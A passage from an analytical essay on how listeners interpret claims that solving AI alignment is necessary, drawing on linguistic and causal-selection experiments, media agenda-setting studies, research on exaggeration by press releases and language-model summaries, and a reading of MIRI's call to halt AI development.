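The experiments also differ from a debate about AI because participants could see all the marbles and only had to judge whether a sentence fitted them. People who hear a claim about alignment can't see the future, so they have to use the sentence to work out what the speaker thinks will happen. They might read more into it than the participants did, because they have no picture to check it against, or they might be more cautious, because they know the speaker can't see the future either. Nadathur and Lassiter expect such caution when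 a speaker has seen only the red marbles and could naturally add "in which case I have no idea". Participants in the button experiments were cautious in the same way.

### "Only if" and "provided that"

"We survive only if we solve alignment" is a standard way to state a necessary condition. But a sentence with "only" usually implies that it would also be true without that word. "Only Peter came" implies that Peter came, as well as that nobody else did. By the same reasoning, the sentence about alignment should imply that we survive if we solve it.

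The linguist Herburger disagrees. In her view, "Only if you work hard do you succeed" implies that hard work sometimes leads to success, but not that it always does. An example from Horn supports her. People can say "I'll go only if you go, and maybe not even then", but "and maybe not even then" sounds odd after "if and only if".

Liu and Barthel (2021), in *Semantics Processing of Conditional Connectives*, tested the German equivalents of "if" and "only if". In one experiment, 18 people read short stories and completed the last sentence. In one story, Kristian is reading the newspaper and decides to cut out an article only if the articles are interesting. They turn out to be interesting, and the participant finishes a sentence about what he cut out. When the condition was met, as it was here, the outcome followed in 89% of completions after "only if" and 100% after "if". When the condition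 wasn't met, the outcome failed to follow in 99% of completions after "only if" and 85% after "if".

Participants almost always treated an "only if" condition as necessary, and usually as sufficient. When the condition was met, the outcome followed in 89% of completions. The other 11% suggest that sufficiency isn't part of the meaning of "only if". But the 89% probably overstates how much "only if" itself leads people to infer sufficiency, because when a story mentions a condition and then says it has been met, readers expect the outcome whether or not they think it was guaranteed.

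Liu and Barthel also tested "provided that" and "on condition that". People treated the German for "provided that" much like "if", while "on condition that" came closest to a two-way claim. With both, participants were almost certain that the outcome would follow once the condition was met. So "We'll be fine provided that we solve alignment" states that alignment is enough and leaves listeners to infer that it is necessary, which means it is not a milder version of the specimen sentence.

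### "Until", "need to", "the key" and "only have to"

Neither team tested these four wordings. The only evidence about them here comes from ordinary examples, and it is weaker than experimental evidence.

"We aren't safe until we solve alignment" describes only the time before we solve it, but listeners may expect safety to follow once we do. Similarly, if a sign outside a shop reads "Closed until the manager arrives", people in the queue expect to get in when she does. The sign would still be accurate if she then had to wait for a locksmith. "Until" also puts events in order, so it can suggest that alignment should come before other work. But the sentence only requires alignment to come before safety, so work on preventing a seizure of power could come earlier or happen at the same time.

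"We need to solve alignment" means that alignment is necessary for some goal, but speakers often leave the goal out. People also use "need to" to tell each other what to do, as in "You need to call your mother," so a listener can easily take a claim about what survival requires as an instruction about what to work on now. This makes the priority reading, which the speaker can still cancel, more likely than the sufficiency reading, especially if Boukendour is right that people don't hear advice as "only if".

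If a speaker says "The key is solving alignment", it is harder to then deny that alignment matters most. "The key is solving alignment, but other things matter more" is close to a contradiction, which suggests that the ranking is part of the meaning. A speaker can more easily add that alignment won't be enough. Even so, a key is what opens a door, so listeners may not think to ask whether anything else is needed.

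"We only have to solve alignment" is the wording that most strongly implies alignment is enough. Similarly, "You only have to ask" means that asking is enough, and usually that it is easy. It doesn't mean that asking is necessary, since you might have got what you wanted anyway. The position of "only" changes the meaning. "We survive only if we solve alignment" means that alignment is necessary, while "To survive, we only have to solve alignment" means that it is sufficient.

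"Only have to" means more than "only" added to "have to". Suppose that to enter a building you need a ticket and either a passport or a driving licence. The ticket is the only specific item you must have, because either form of ID will do. But it would be misleading to tell a visitor, "You only have to bring a ticket."

The table compares the wordings, with "necessary" and "enough" short for necessary and enough for a good outcome.

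| Wording | Literal content | Stronger reading it invites |
|---|---|---|
| "We lose if we don't solve alignment" | Necessary | Enough |
| "We lose unless we solve alignment" | Necessary; the speaker also takes for granted that solving it makes some difference | Enough, probably more often than with "if we don't" |
| "No future goes well unless we solve alignment" | Necessary; the speaker also takes for granted that solving it makes some difference | Enough, probably less often than with "We lose unless" |
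| "We survive only if we solve alignment" | Necessary | Enough |
| "We'll be fine provided that we solve alignment" | Enough | Necessary as well |
| "We aren't safe until we solve alignment" | No safety before somebody solves it | Safety from then on; alignment should come first |
| "We need to solve alignment" | Necessary for a goal that the speaker may not name | Alignment should come first |
| "The key is solving alignment" | Alignment matters most | Enough |
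| "We only have to solve alignment" | Enough | Easy, with no need to work on anything else |

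## Why is the condition that is mentioned taken for the most important one?

When people explain a fire, they usually name the spark, although the fire also needed oxygen. Philosophers call this causal selection, which means picking one of several necessary factors and calling it "the cause". People may do the same when they interpret what someone else says, and so take the condition mentioned for the most important one. Suppose a good future needs alignment, no seizure of power and institutions that adapt, and a speaker mentions only alignment. Listeners may treat alignment as the cause, like the spark, and the other two as background conditions, like the oxygen.

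### Why people name the spark

In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill argued that the real cause of an event is the whole set of conditions behind it, and that people are capricious in singling one out as the cause. If he was right, listeners can't learn much about a condition from the fact that somebody mentioned it.

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that people tend to pick whatever is abnormal in the circumstances as the cause. For example, air nearly always contains oxygen, so oxygen can't explain why a building burned today and not yesterday.

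Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, reverse the example. If matches were always being struck but oxygen was rarely present, people should be more willing to say that oxygen caused a fire. Breaking a rule also counts as abnormal, even when it is common. In a story from earlier experiments, a receptionist allows administrative assistants to take pens from her desk. Professors are not allowed to, but they do it anyway. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later she has none left to write down an important message. People tend to say that the professor caused the problem, but they are less inclined to say so when the receptionist allows professors to take pens too.

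Icard and colleagues ran two experiments. In one story, a motion detector goes off if more than one person enters an office. Suzy is supposed to come in that morning, and Billy either is or isn't supposed to. Both come in, and the detector goes off. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Billy caused it. In another version, one person is enough to set it off. The first experiment used four stories about broken rules and had 426 participants after exclusions, and the second used four about unlikely events and had 370. The table gives the average ratings.

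| Type of story | Factor is abnormal | Factor is normal |
|---|---|---|
| Broken rule, both factors needed | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Broken rule, either factor enough | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Unlikely event, both factors needed | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Unlikely event, either factor enough | 3.89 | 4.67 |

When both factors were needed, participants saw a factor as more of a cause if it was abnormal, as Hart and Honoré would expect. When either factor alone was enough, they saw a factor as more of a cause if it was normal.

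To explain the reversal, Icard and colleagues suggest that people judge causes by imagining alternatives, and that they more readily imagine normal ones. If people imagine the factor absent, they check whether the outcome would have failed to happen. If they imagine it present, they check whether the outcome would still have happened had other things been different. For a factor with probability p, this gives:

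causal strength = (1 − p) × necessity + p × sufficiency

When the outcome needs every factor, necessity is 1, and sufficiency is the probability that all the other factors are present. The model was built for two factors, but it extends easily to the three conditions from the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.3 for alignment, 0.8 for no seizure of power and 0.9 for institutions. If pᵢ is a condition's probability and P is the overall chance of success (0.216), the condition's sufficiency is P / pᵢ, so its causal strength is 1 − pᵢ + P. Causal strength is therefore 0.916 for alignment, 0.416 for no seizure of power and 0.316 for institutions. If all three conditions held and things went well, the model predicts that people would give most of the credit to alignment.

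This measure always ranks the least probable condition first. The ranking by marginal gain does too, when the conditions are independent and nobody can bypass them. So people who name the spark as the cause of a fire are often naming the condition that most limits the chance of one.

The specimen sentence is about losing, though, and any one of the three failures is enough to lose. People should therefore favour the most likely failure, as they did in the stories where either factor was enough. That is again alignment, with a probability of 0.7, so both ways of looking at the future give the same answer.

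How strong a cause one condition seems also depends on how likely the other conditions are. In an earlier experiment that Icard and colleagues describe, Alex wins a game if a coin lands heads and two dice total more than 2, as they almost certainly will. People gave the coin less credit for his win when the dice had to total more than 11, although nothing about the coin had changed. By the same reasoning, anyone who comes to think alignment is less likely should see the other conditions as weaker causes of success, even if those conditions are as necessary as before.

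### What listeners infer from a speaker's choice

These experiments asked people to judge causes for themselves. A listener has to work out why somebody else named one.

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, treat explaining as a kind of conversation. On their account, "E because C" is literally true if C is any one of the causes of E, so it doesn't rank the causes. Listeners learn more by combining the remark with what they already know. When Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned and she says she was just in Rome, he can infer that it was sunny there. If he had already known about the trip, her answer might not have helped. Speakers therefore have a reason to mention what their listeners don't know, which may not be what matters most. Someone might talk about alignment because the audience has never heard of it, and leave out coups because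 everyone already knows they are bad.

*Inference From Explanation* (Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, 2022) gives an example in which a listener can learn from the speaker's choice of which condition to mention. Your flatmate Suzy needs to pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. You remember that she is good at one and bad at the other, but not which. You hear her cheering and ask what happened, and she replies, "I got into med school because I passed anatomy!" You would probably guess that anatomy was her weak subject, although she needed physiology just as much.

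In their first experiment, some participants saw a version of the motion detector story, and others watched billiard balls. One ball had an 80% chance of getting past a barrier and another had a 20% chance. Depending on the group, a third ball went through a gate either if both got past or if at least one did. Participants saw both balls get past, then chose which one to name in explaining what happened. Across the two scenarios, 89% named the abnormal cause when both were needed, and 32% did so when either was enough.

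Participants then read an explanation by a man called Ben, who had watched a similar scene and named one of the two causes. They could see whether both causes were needed, but not which was abnormal. They used a slider to say which scene Ben had watched, where 100 meant that he had definitely named the abnormal cause and 50 meant unsure. The 154 participants averaged about 85 when both causes were needed and 41 when either was enough. If they expected Ben to choose as they had, and thought the two scenes equally likely beforehand, their answers should have been 89 and 32 according to probability theory. Their averages were on the same side of 50 as these predictions, but a little closer to it.

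When several conditions are all necessary, people assume that a speaker who names one has picked the one that is usually missing. A historian who wrote that AI went well "because researchers solved alignment" would lead readers to think that solving alignment was the condition nobody could count on. If the conditions were independent, that would make alignment the bottleneck. Readers would still need to know what resources each condition required to conclude that alignment had been the priority.

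In the second experiment, 143 participants knew which cause was abnormal but not whether both causes were needed. On a scale where 100 meant that both were definitely needed, they averaged 74 when Ben named the abnormal cause and 27 when he named the normal one. This suggests that the priority and sufficiency readings don't always go together. A reader who already believes that alignment is unlikely, and sees the historian credit it, should infer that success needed other things as well.

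The specimen doesn't explain something that has happened, so applying these results to it is an extrapolation. Kirfel and colleagues suspect that people reason about conditionals in a similar way, but they didn't test that. The specimen is also about losing, which any one failure is enough to cause, and participants drew much weaker conclusions when either cause was enough. Listeners may therefore rank alignment first more confidently when they are thinking about what success requires than about what could cause failure.

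### When a mention is good evidence

Ben had to name one of two causes, and participants knew of no reason for his choice except what he had seen. People who talk about AI often have other reasons for choosing what to mention. A listener should learn less from a mention if the speaker was likely to make it anyway.

Suppose a listener thinks that alignment, institutional reform and preventing a seizure of power each have a 1/3 probability of being the bottleneck. A generalist, who follows all three and knows which one it is, mentions alignment with probability 0.8 if it is the bottleneck and 0.1 if it isn't. The probability that the generalist mentions alignment and it is the bottleneck is 1/3 × 0.8, or about 0.267. The probability that the generalist mentions alignment and something else is the bottleneck is 2/3 × 0.1, or about 0.067. After hearing the generalist mention alignment, the listener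 should therefore put the probability that it is the bottleneck at 0.267 / (0.267 + 0.067) = 0.80.

An alignment specialist is likely to talk about alignment whether or not it is the bottleneck. If the probability of mentioning it is 0.95 when it is the bottleneck and 0.90 when it isn't, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.35 that it is. The listener has learned almost nothing about which condition matters most, even if the specialist knows more about AI than the generalist.

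| Speaker | Chance of mention if alignment is the bottleneck | Chance of mention if it isn't | Listener's probability after a mention | Listener's probability after no mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Specialist | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Equally likely to be either | 0.875 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

How far a mention of alignment should move the listener depends on the ratio between the speaker's chances of making it when alignment is the bottleneck and when it isn't. The generalist is eight times as likely to mention alignment when it is the bottleneck, while the specialist is only about 1.06 times as likely. Ten specialists who formed their views independently would together move the listener from 0.33 to 0.46, much less than one generalist would. Specialists in the same field read and teach each other, so ten of them would move the listener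 even less.

Listeners learn more when a specialist talks about something other than their specialty. If an alignment researcher speaks about AI without mentioning alignment, the listener's probability that alignment is the most important condition should fall from 0.33 to 0.20.

The last row of the table applies when the listener doesn't know whether the speaker is a specialist or a generalist. Because specialists mention alignment much more often, a listener who hears it mentioned should raise the probability that the speaker is a specialist from 0.50 to 0.73. The figure in that row, 0.47, is therefore closer to the specialist's figure than to the generalist's. How often an audience hears from each kind of speaker depends partly on whom journalists and event organisers quote or invite.

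### Do listeners allow for the speaker's job?

Kirfel and colleagues expect listeners to use what they know about a speaker. If someone always names the abnormal cause, for example, listeners can't tell from that choice whether both causes were needed. But Ben, the speaker in their experiments, had no job and no known habits, so the experiments couldn't show whether listeners use such knowledge.

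People who know nothing about a speaker seem to interpret what the speaker says by what they would have said themselves. In the second experiment, 80 participants had named the abnormal cause when both causes were needed and the normal one when either was enough. Their conclusions about Ben's scene shifted by 59 points on average depending on which cause he named. For the 44 who had named the abnormal cause in both cases, the shift was 31 points. This second group would have named the abnormal cause anyway, so they had less reason to infer anything from Ben naming it.

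When a specialist talks to the public, listeners who would mention alignment only if they thought it was the main obstacle may assume the same of the specialist, and end up at 0.80 when they should be at 0.35.

There is better evidence that listeners allow for a speaker's ignorance, since participants in the button experiments mostly stopped reading Mary's silence as denial when she hadn't pressed the button. Allowing for a speaker's job is harder. Mary's ignorance was visible and gave people a simple reason not to draw a conclusion, but a specialist may be well informed and sincere, so the listener has to ask what the same person would have said if the facts had been different. It would be easy to test this by telling participants that Ben repairs one of the two barriers for a living. If they allow for his job, they should conclude less from his mentioning that barrier.

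### The case for the listener

Many people who stress one condition do think it matters most, and listeners who take them to mean that are not reading too much into their words.

Experimental evidence suggests that speakers name causes partly to tell people where to act. In *Do as I explain*, Kirfel, Harding and colleagues had 590 people play a game with a fictional teammate. A blue switch came on 80% of the time and an orange one 20%. In one version, the team won a point if both were on. After a winning round, the teammate was about to get the chance to turn on one switch herself. She knew the rules but not the probabilities, and asked, "Why did we score a point in the last round?" Participants could name either switch or say that both explanations were equally good.

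Both switches were causes, so the even-handed answer was the most accurate. But naming the orange switch was more useful, because turning it on would give the team an 80% chance of another point, compared with 20% for the blue one. Across twelve versions of the game, participants tended to favour explanations that pointed to the best switch to change. A model in which speakers cared only about being useful had a correlation of 0.61 with the explanations people chose, and the researchers think speakers balance usefulness against accuracy.

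In one version, which is close to the specimen sentence, the team lost a point if either switch was on, and the teammate could turn one off. The best choice was the blue switch, because it was more likely to cause a loss. If people talk about AI in the same way, a speaker who names failed alignment is telling the audience which danger to tackle, and the audience is right to take it as advice.

Listeners have another reason to look for a ranking, which is that the sentence would be just as true of the other two conditions, so its truth can't explain why the speaker picked alignment. The speaker may have picked it because they think it matters most, or because of their job, the topic of the event or a previous speaker's claim that alignment doesn't matter. A fair listener has to weigh these explanations against each other.

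The speaker's job can also support the priority reading. Some researchers presumably went into alignment because they thought it was the most important problem, and a listener who assumes this about a specialist may well be right. But the specialist formed that belief before the talk, and would probably have given the talk whether or not the belief was true. Hearing the specialist say that alignment is necessary therefore shouldn't make the listener much more confident that it is the most important problem.

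The game was also simpler than life because both switches cost the same to change, so the bottleneck was automatically the priority. A speaker can sincerely call alignment the bottleneck and have no opinion about what each change would cost. Listeners who conclude that alignment should be funded first are making an inference that the speaker didn't make.

### How to tell what a speaker meant

The most direct evidence of whether a speaker ranks alignment above other conditions is a comparison the speaker makes. "Alignment before everything else" is a ranking, while "I'd say the same about coups" puts another condition on the same level. If the speaker makes no comparison, an interviewer can ask for one. The interviewer can ask about the bottleneck with "Which would you rather make ten percentage points more likely, solving alignment or preventing a seizure of power?" and about the priority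 with "Where should the next million go?" The same person may answer the two questions differently, and someone who has no answer to either probably wasn't ranking anything.

What a remark means also depends on the question that prompted it. A speaker may use the same sentence to rank alignment above other conditions when answering a funder, and to say only that it is necessary when answering an optimist. It is therefore worth checking the full transcript before criticising a quotation.

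The speaker's statements to other audiences also help show whether they think alignment matters most. If the same person warns defence officials that we lose unless we prevent a coup, the sentence about alignment was probably one of several claims about what is necessary. How people spend their working time is weaker evidence, since they may work on alignment only because they are good at it. The choices of a funder with money for several causes are better evidence, especially the choice of the next grant, because past totals may reflect needs that have since been met.

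If a speaker says in the original talk that they are not ranking alignment above other conditions, that is good evidence that they didn't mean to. A denial that comes only after criticism is harder to interpret, because a speaker who did mean that alignment comes first can always say they only claimed it was necessary.

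## What do news coverage and policy debate add?

The experiments above gave people a single remark to interpret. Most people learn about AI over months, from many speakers and usually at second hand, so they can end up with a stronger claim than any of those speakers made. Heavy coverage of one danger can lead people to give it more weight. Writers and language models may drop qualifiers when they repeat a claim. People who set budgets need to know what to fund first, so they may take "we fail without it" as the answer.

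### Repetition changes what people weigh

Agenda setting is the effect of news coverage on which problems the public considers important. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, tested it on residents of New Haven, Connecticut, who came to Yale University on four consecutive days to watch the evening news. The researchers had edited recordings of the previous night's broadcast, adding real stories from an archive and cutting others, but the viewers believed the recordings were unedited.

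In the first experiment, in November 1980, 13 people saw 18 minutes of reports on weaknesses in American defences over four days, while 15 people saw nothing about defence. Everyone answered four questions about each of eight national problems the day before the first broadcast and again the day after the last. The questions, such as how important the problem was and how much they talked about it, gave each problem a score from 4 to 20. The defence group ended 0.90 points higher on defence than their first answers predicted, and the control group 0.79 points lower. These shifts are small, but defence rose from sixth place to second in the defence group's ranking, behind inflation.

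A second experiment, in February 1981, had 44 viewers in three groups. Defence rose from sixth to fourth among viewers who saw reports about it, and pollution rose from fifth to second among those who saw reports about pollution. Reports about inflation had no effect, probably because viewers had already given it an average score of 18.5. Coverage of alignment should likewise have little effect on people who already rank it first.

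The broadcasts also affected how viewers judged President Carter, an effect the researchers called priming. In the second experiment, viewers' ratings of Carter on defence correlated with their ratings of his overall performance at 0.88 if they had seen the defence reports and 0.53 if they hadn't. The first experiment gave less consistent results, with the defence reports strengthening the link with ratings of his overall performance but weakening the link with ratings of his competence. If priming works the same way for AI, people who have read a lot about alignment may judge a government's whole AI policy by what it does about alignment.

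Emphasis within a single story can also affect people's views. Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997), in *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, showed people one of two local news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One presented the rally as a matter of free speech, and the other as a disruption of public order. People who saw the free-speech report were more tolerant of the Klan. The reports changed how important people thought public order was, but not how readily ideas about free speech and public order came to mind. A second experiment, with a simulated electronic news service, had the same result.

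An invented example shows how a change of weights can reverse a decision. Suppose a funder is choosing between a grant for alignment and a grant for preventing coups, and rates how much good each would do against each danger on a scale from 0 to 10. The alignment grant gets 7 against loss of control and 2 against seizures of power, and the coup-prevention grant gets 2 and 8. If both dangers have a weight of 0.5, the alignment grant scores 4.5 and the coup-prevention grant 5.0. After months of news about rogue AI, the funder gives loss of control a weight of 0.6 and seizures of power 0.4. The alignment grant now wins by 5.0 to 4.4, even though the funder has learned nothing new about either grant.

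The funder also hasn't inferred anything about what a speaker meant, which is how emphasis differs from implicature. A speaker can remove the implicature by saying "I don't mean that alignment matters most," but if they then talk about alignment for fifty minutes, the audience still spends that time thinking about it. Emphasis can build up across speakers even if none of them has exaggerated. It makes the priority reading more likely, but it gives nobody a reason to think alignment would be enough.

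Viewers in New Haven could still have been reasoning about a speaker, in this case the editors who chose what to broadcast. A viewer who trusted those editors might conclude from several days of defence stories that defence matters. Iyengar and colleagues didn't ask about this, but they found that viewers who remembered more of the reports were no more likely to have changed their minds. Viewers who had silently argued with the reports changed their minds less, and tended to know more about politics. The researchers suggest that emphasis may work automatically on people who know little about politics, while better-informed viewers think critically about what they see.

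The groups were tiny, and the researchers measured the effects only one day after the last broadcast. Iyengar and Kinder later supported the basic finding in *News That Matters* with more experiments and an analysis of opinion surveys. But these studies date from when a few television channels reached most Americans. Bennett and Iyengar (2008) expected research on media effects to enter another unsettled period. If people now choose their own news, those who follow AI closely may see alignment stressed every day while others hardly hear of it.

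### How qualifiers disappear

A researcher might say that alignment is necessary but nowhere near enough, and that it is one of several things we need. If a journalist shortens this to "alignment is essential", readers never see the words that would have prevented either misreading.

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, and 668 related news stories, with the journal articles behind them. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: more direct advice than the article gave, stronger causal claims, and conclusions about humans that went further than the article did when the research was on animals, cells or simulations. They rated causal claims on a seven-point scale, with "Drinking wine is associated with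 increased cancer rates" low, "might increase cancer risk" higher, and "increases cancer risk" at the top.

The table shows how often each kind of exaggeration occurred. Each row covers only the press releases and news stories where it was possible.

| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it, if the press release did | News stories that contained it, if the press release didn't |
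|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger causal claim | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Further-reaching conclusion about humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

These figures imply that about 70% of the news stories with an inflated causal claim followed a press release that already had one. Scientists usually approve press releases about their work, so Sumner and colleagues hold the scientists largely responsible. But they note that their evidence is correlational. Some journal articles may invite exaggeration, so a press officer and a journalist could each have inflated the same claim independently.

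At least one news story followed 57% of the press releases with inflated causal claims and 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Caveats were rare and showed no sign of reducing coverage, although press officers may have included them only when they were already confident of getting some. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports that inflated causal claims later became less common.

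The table's row on advice is the most relevant to claims about alignment. A writer who changes "alignment is necessary" to "governments should fund alignment first" turns a claim about the world into advice and adds a ranking. The health studies show that writers often make advice more direct, but they don't show how often writers add a ranking.

### What language models do to a careful claim

People now also use language models to summarise research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They called a conclusion generalised if it dropped words like "many" or "75%", described past results in the present tense, or recommended an action. In one case, researchers wrote that a treatment for blocked arteries "was safe and could be performed successfully"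 in certain patients, and DeepSeek's summary was that it "is a safe and effective treatment option".

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had generalised conclusions. The next table shows how many of the summaries had them when the researchers only asked for a summary, and how many did when they also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
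| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy worsened the results for every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared 600 model summaries of full medical articles with summaries by human experts. The odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high in the model summaries.

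Models rarely turned findings into recommendations. In the older models' summaries, this happened in 0.5% to 5% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Changes from a recommendation to a plain description were about as common. One of the recommendations added something close to a ranking. The original researchers wrote that their results supported using the Mediterranean diet to prevent further heart disease, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet should be considered as a "preferred" approach.

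Human writers then dropped qualifiers from the study itself. Utrecht University announced in a press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, that models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The 73% came from one model with one prompt, and the researchers had checked whether conclusions were broader than the original, not whether they were wrong. Live Science's news report *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* applied the fivefold figure to all 4,900 summaries and to versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek. That figure came from a comparison with experts that covered only the 600 article summaries, none of which Llama wrote.

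Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested newer models on a different kind of change. They asked models to paraphrase sentences from scientific papers or rewrite them as newspaper reports, then checked whether the new version sounded more or less certain. Another language model made the comparisons. Its judgments matched the average opinion of 129 people better than a typical individual's did. But people often disagreed, so the percentages are rough.

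Five models changed the level of certainty in 38% to 64% of paraphrases and 44% to 75% of newspaper versions. Most of the models raised it more often than they lowered it. Among larger models given the newspaper task, GPT-5.4 raised certainty in 15% of cases and lowered it in 31%, while Claude Opus 4.7 raised it in 32% and lowered it in 24%. Repeated rewriting made little further difference to the scientific sentences. But with radiology reports, the share of sentences that Claude Haiku 4.5 had made more certain grew from 20% after one paraphrase to 40% after five.

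Instructions helped more in Belem and colleagues' study than in the earlier one by Peters and Chin-Yee. When Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the same level of certainty, the share of newspaper versions with changed certainty fell from 64% to 42%, and the remaining errors were split about evenly between overstating and understating certainty. With the randomness of the model's output set to zero, Peters and Chin-Yee got fewer generalised conclusions, while Belem and colleagues got more changes in certainty. They measured different things, so both results may be right.

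Even if news coverage keeps a scientist's wording, readers may understand it differently. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 192 laypeople and 240 experts about unqualified statements such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Laypeople rated the statements as more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek gave even higher ratings. A similar gap could arise with alignment, since a researcher may leave out "but this won't be enough" because colleagues take it for granted, though the public has no reason to.

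None of these studies used the phrase "necessary but not sufficient", so they can't show how often people or models drop its second half. Dropping it might be harder to notice than the changes they measured, because a summary with only "alignment is necessary" is still true and just as certain as the original.

### "What should we do first?"

A committee with money for one new programme needs a ranking of problems, as does a senator with five minutes to question a witness or an interviewer who asks about "the biggest risk". If a witness says "Unless we solve alignment, we lose", the senator may well hear that alignment matters most, though the witness has said only that it is necessary.

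The senator is also choosing among particular options. A remark that ranks one set of options correctly can be wrong about another, and people who repeat the remark can easily leave out which options it compared. In American education policy, for example, research suggests that teachers influence achievement more than anything else in schools, but many people repeat the finding as if teachers mattered more than anything else at all.

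RAND's *Teachers Matter* gives the careful version: "among school-related factors, teachers matter most". Researchers estimate that teachers affect reading and maths test scores two to three times as much as any other school factor. RAND also mentions students' characteristics, families and neighbourhoods, but doesn't claim that teachers matter more than those.

The Obama administration used a looser version in its plan for renewing the main federal law on schools. The plan called what happens between teachers and their students "the primary determinant of student success", out of all the work people do "at every level of our education system". The claim is still limited to schools, but a reader could easily take "every level" as emphasis. "Success" is also broader than the test scores the researchers had measured.

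Matthew Di Carlo criticised this wording in the Shanker Institute's *Teachers Matter, But So Do Words*. He wrote that students and their families account for about 60% of the differences in achievement and schooling for about 20%, including 10 to 15% from teachers. The remaining 20% is unexplained. He suspected, but said he couldn't prove, that many Americans saw teachers as a "silver bullet", more important than any other factor and perhaps than all the others combined. If he was right, these Americans were making mistakes much like the sufficiency and priority readings. He expected them to blame teachers for the effects of poverty and to look for immediate, miraculous results from teacher-quality policies.

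Di Carlo added that teachers still have a substantial influence, which the percentages can hide. If background and teaching act independently, the size of each effect is proportional to the square root of its share of the variation. A student whose teacher is one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) better than average would then score 0.32 to 0.39 standard deviations higher. The same improvement in background would add about 0.77, two to two and a half times as much, even though background accounts for four to six times as much of the variation.

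These shares don't measure necessity either. Having a teacher at all may be necessary for most students, but if every student has one, it explains none of the differences between them. The shares also don't show where money would do the most good, because they leave out the cost of changing each factor.

The loose version probably appealed to policymakers because it answered their question. Di Carlo acknowledges that education policy can directly address only what happens in schools, and Education Next's *In Schools, Teacher Quality Matters Most* similarly says that policymakers have more direct control over schools and teachers than over families' social and economic status. An education department that asks which part of schooling to improve can reasonably take "teachers" as the answer, but a finance ministry that could also spend the money on reducing child poverty needs a comparison that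 includes options outside schools.

The same could happen with alignment. Suppose a foundation that funds only technical research asks a researcher which problem is most important, and the researcher says "alignment". That may be the right answer for the foundation. But a legislator who later reads that experts consider alignment the most important problem may rank it above laws on who can control powerful AI systems, although the researcher never compared the two.

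Di Carlo proposed adding a few words to explain that the claim about teachers leaves out students' backgrounds and other factors that schools don't control. A reader commenting on his article suggested saying instead that "the most important factor in determining student growth is the teacher", which again fails to limit the claim to factors within schools. The reader may have thought the word "growth" made that limit unnecessary, since measuring a student's progress allows for where the student started. But a student's home life can also affect how quickly they improve.

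## How have statements about AI alignment been heard?

People who repeat a claim about alignment rarely explain how they got to their version of it. When the original is also public, a reader can compare the two and check what else the speaker said. A few such comparisons can show how misreadings happen, though not how common they are.

### A halt until someone solves the problem

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that began working on alignment in the early 2000s and now mainly warns people about superintelligence. On its About page, MIRI calls human extinction from AI "a live possibility" and says that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether". It wants the halt to last "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved".

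Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, quotes this statement as a sign that even prominent critics of AI treat alignment as "the central solution to AI risk". He takes MIRI to believe that alignment is central, that people could solve it once and for all, and that they could then safely go back to developing AI.

If "central" means that alignment work should come first, he has misread MIRI. On the same page, MIRI says that nobody is on track to solve alignment before companies build smarter-than-human AI, and that its priority now is to tell the world about the danger. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI says it has put policy, communications and governance research ahead of technical alignment research. It aims to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide, and it believes that nothing less will prevent disaster.

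MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* also proposes an "off-switch" that would let governments restrict AI development or shut it down. Governments would have to find out who is developing AI, track the hardware, and confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites. The off-switch would prevent extinction only if it reached far enough and people used it in time, and countries would have to stop treating AI as a contest. Elsewhere, MIRI says that human survival depends on a globally enforced moratorium, which is also a claim of necessity, but about what governments must do rather than about alignment.

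Großmann is right in a weaker sense. MIRI wants the halt to last until someone solves alignment, so alignment is central to how it thinks the emergency would end.

His claim about safety is harder to judge. If a council closes a bridge until engineers repair a cracked support, drivers can expect it to reopen after the repair, but they can't conclude that the council thinks nobody will ever crash on it. Similarly, readers can infer that once someone solved alignment, MIRI would stop asking for a halt and would think the main danger of extinction had passed. They can't tell from the sentence whether MIRI thinks the future would also be safe from dictators armed with obedient AI. MIRI doesn't say on its About page whether solving alignment would be enough. It exists to prevent extinction, so it may not have been discussing anything else.

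"Once and for all" is Großmann's phrase, not MIRI's, but the word "solved" is easily read that way. Carlsmith admits it sounds strange to say that someone solved a problem and later failed at it. He uses the word that way anyway, because he thinks trying to secure the future permanently would mean trying to control it too much. Großmann's reading is a reasonable guess about what most people mean by "solved", though MIRI may not mean that.

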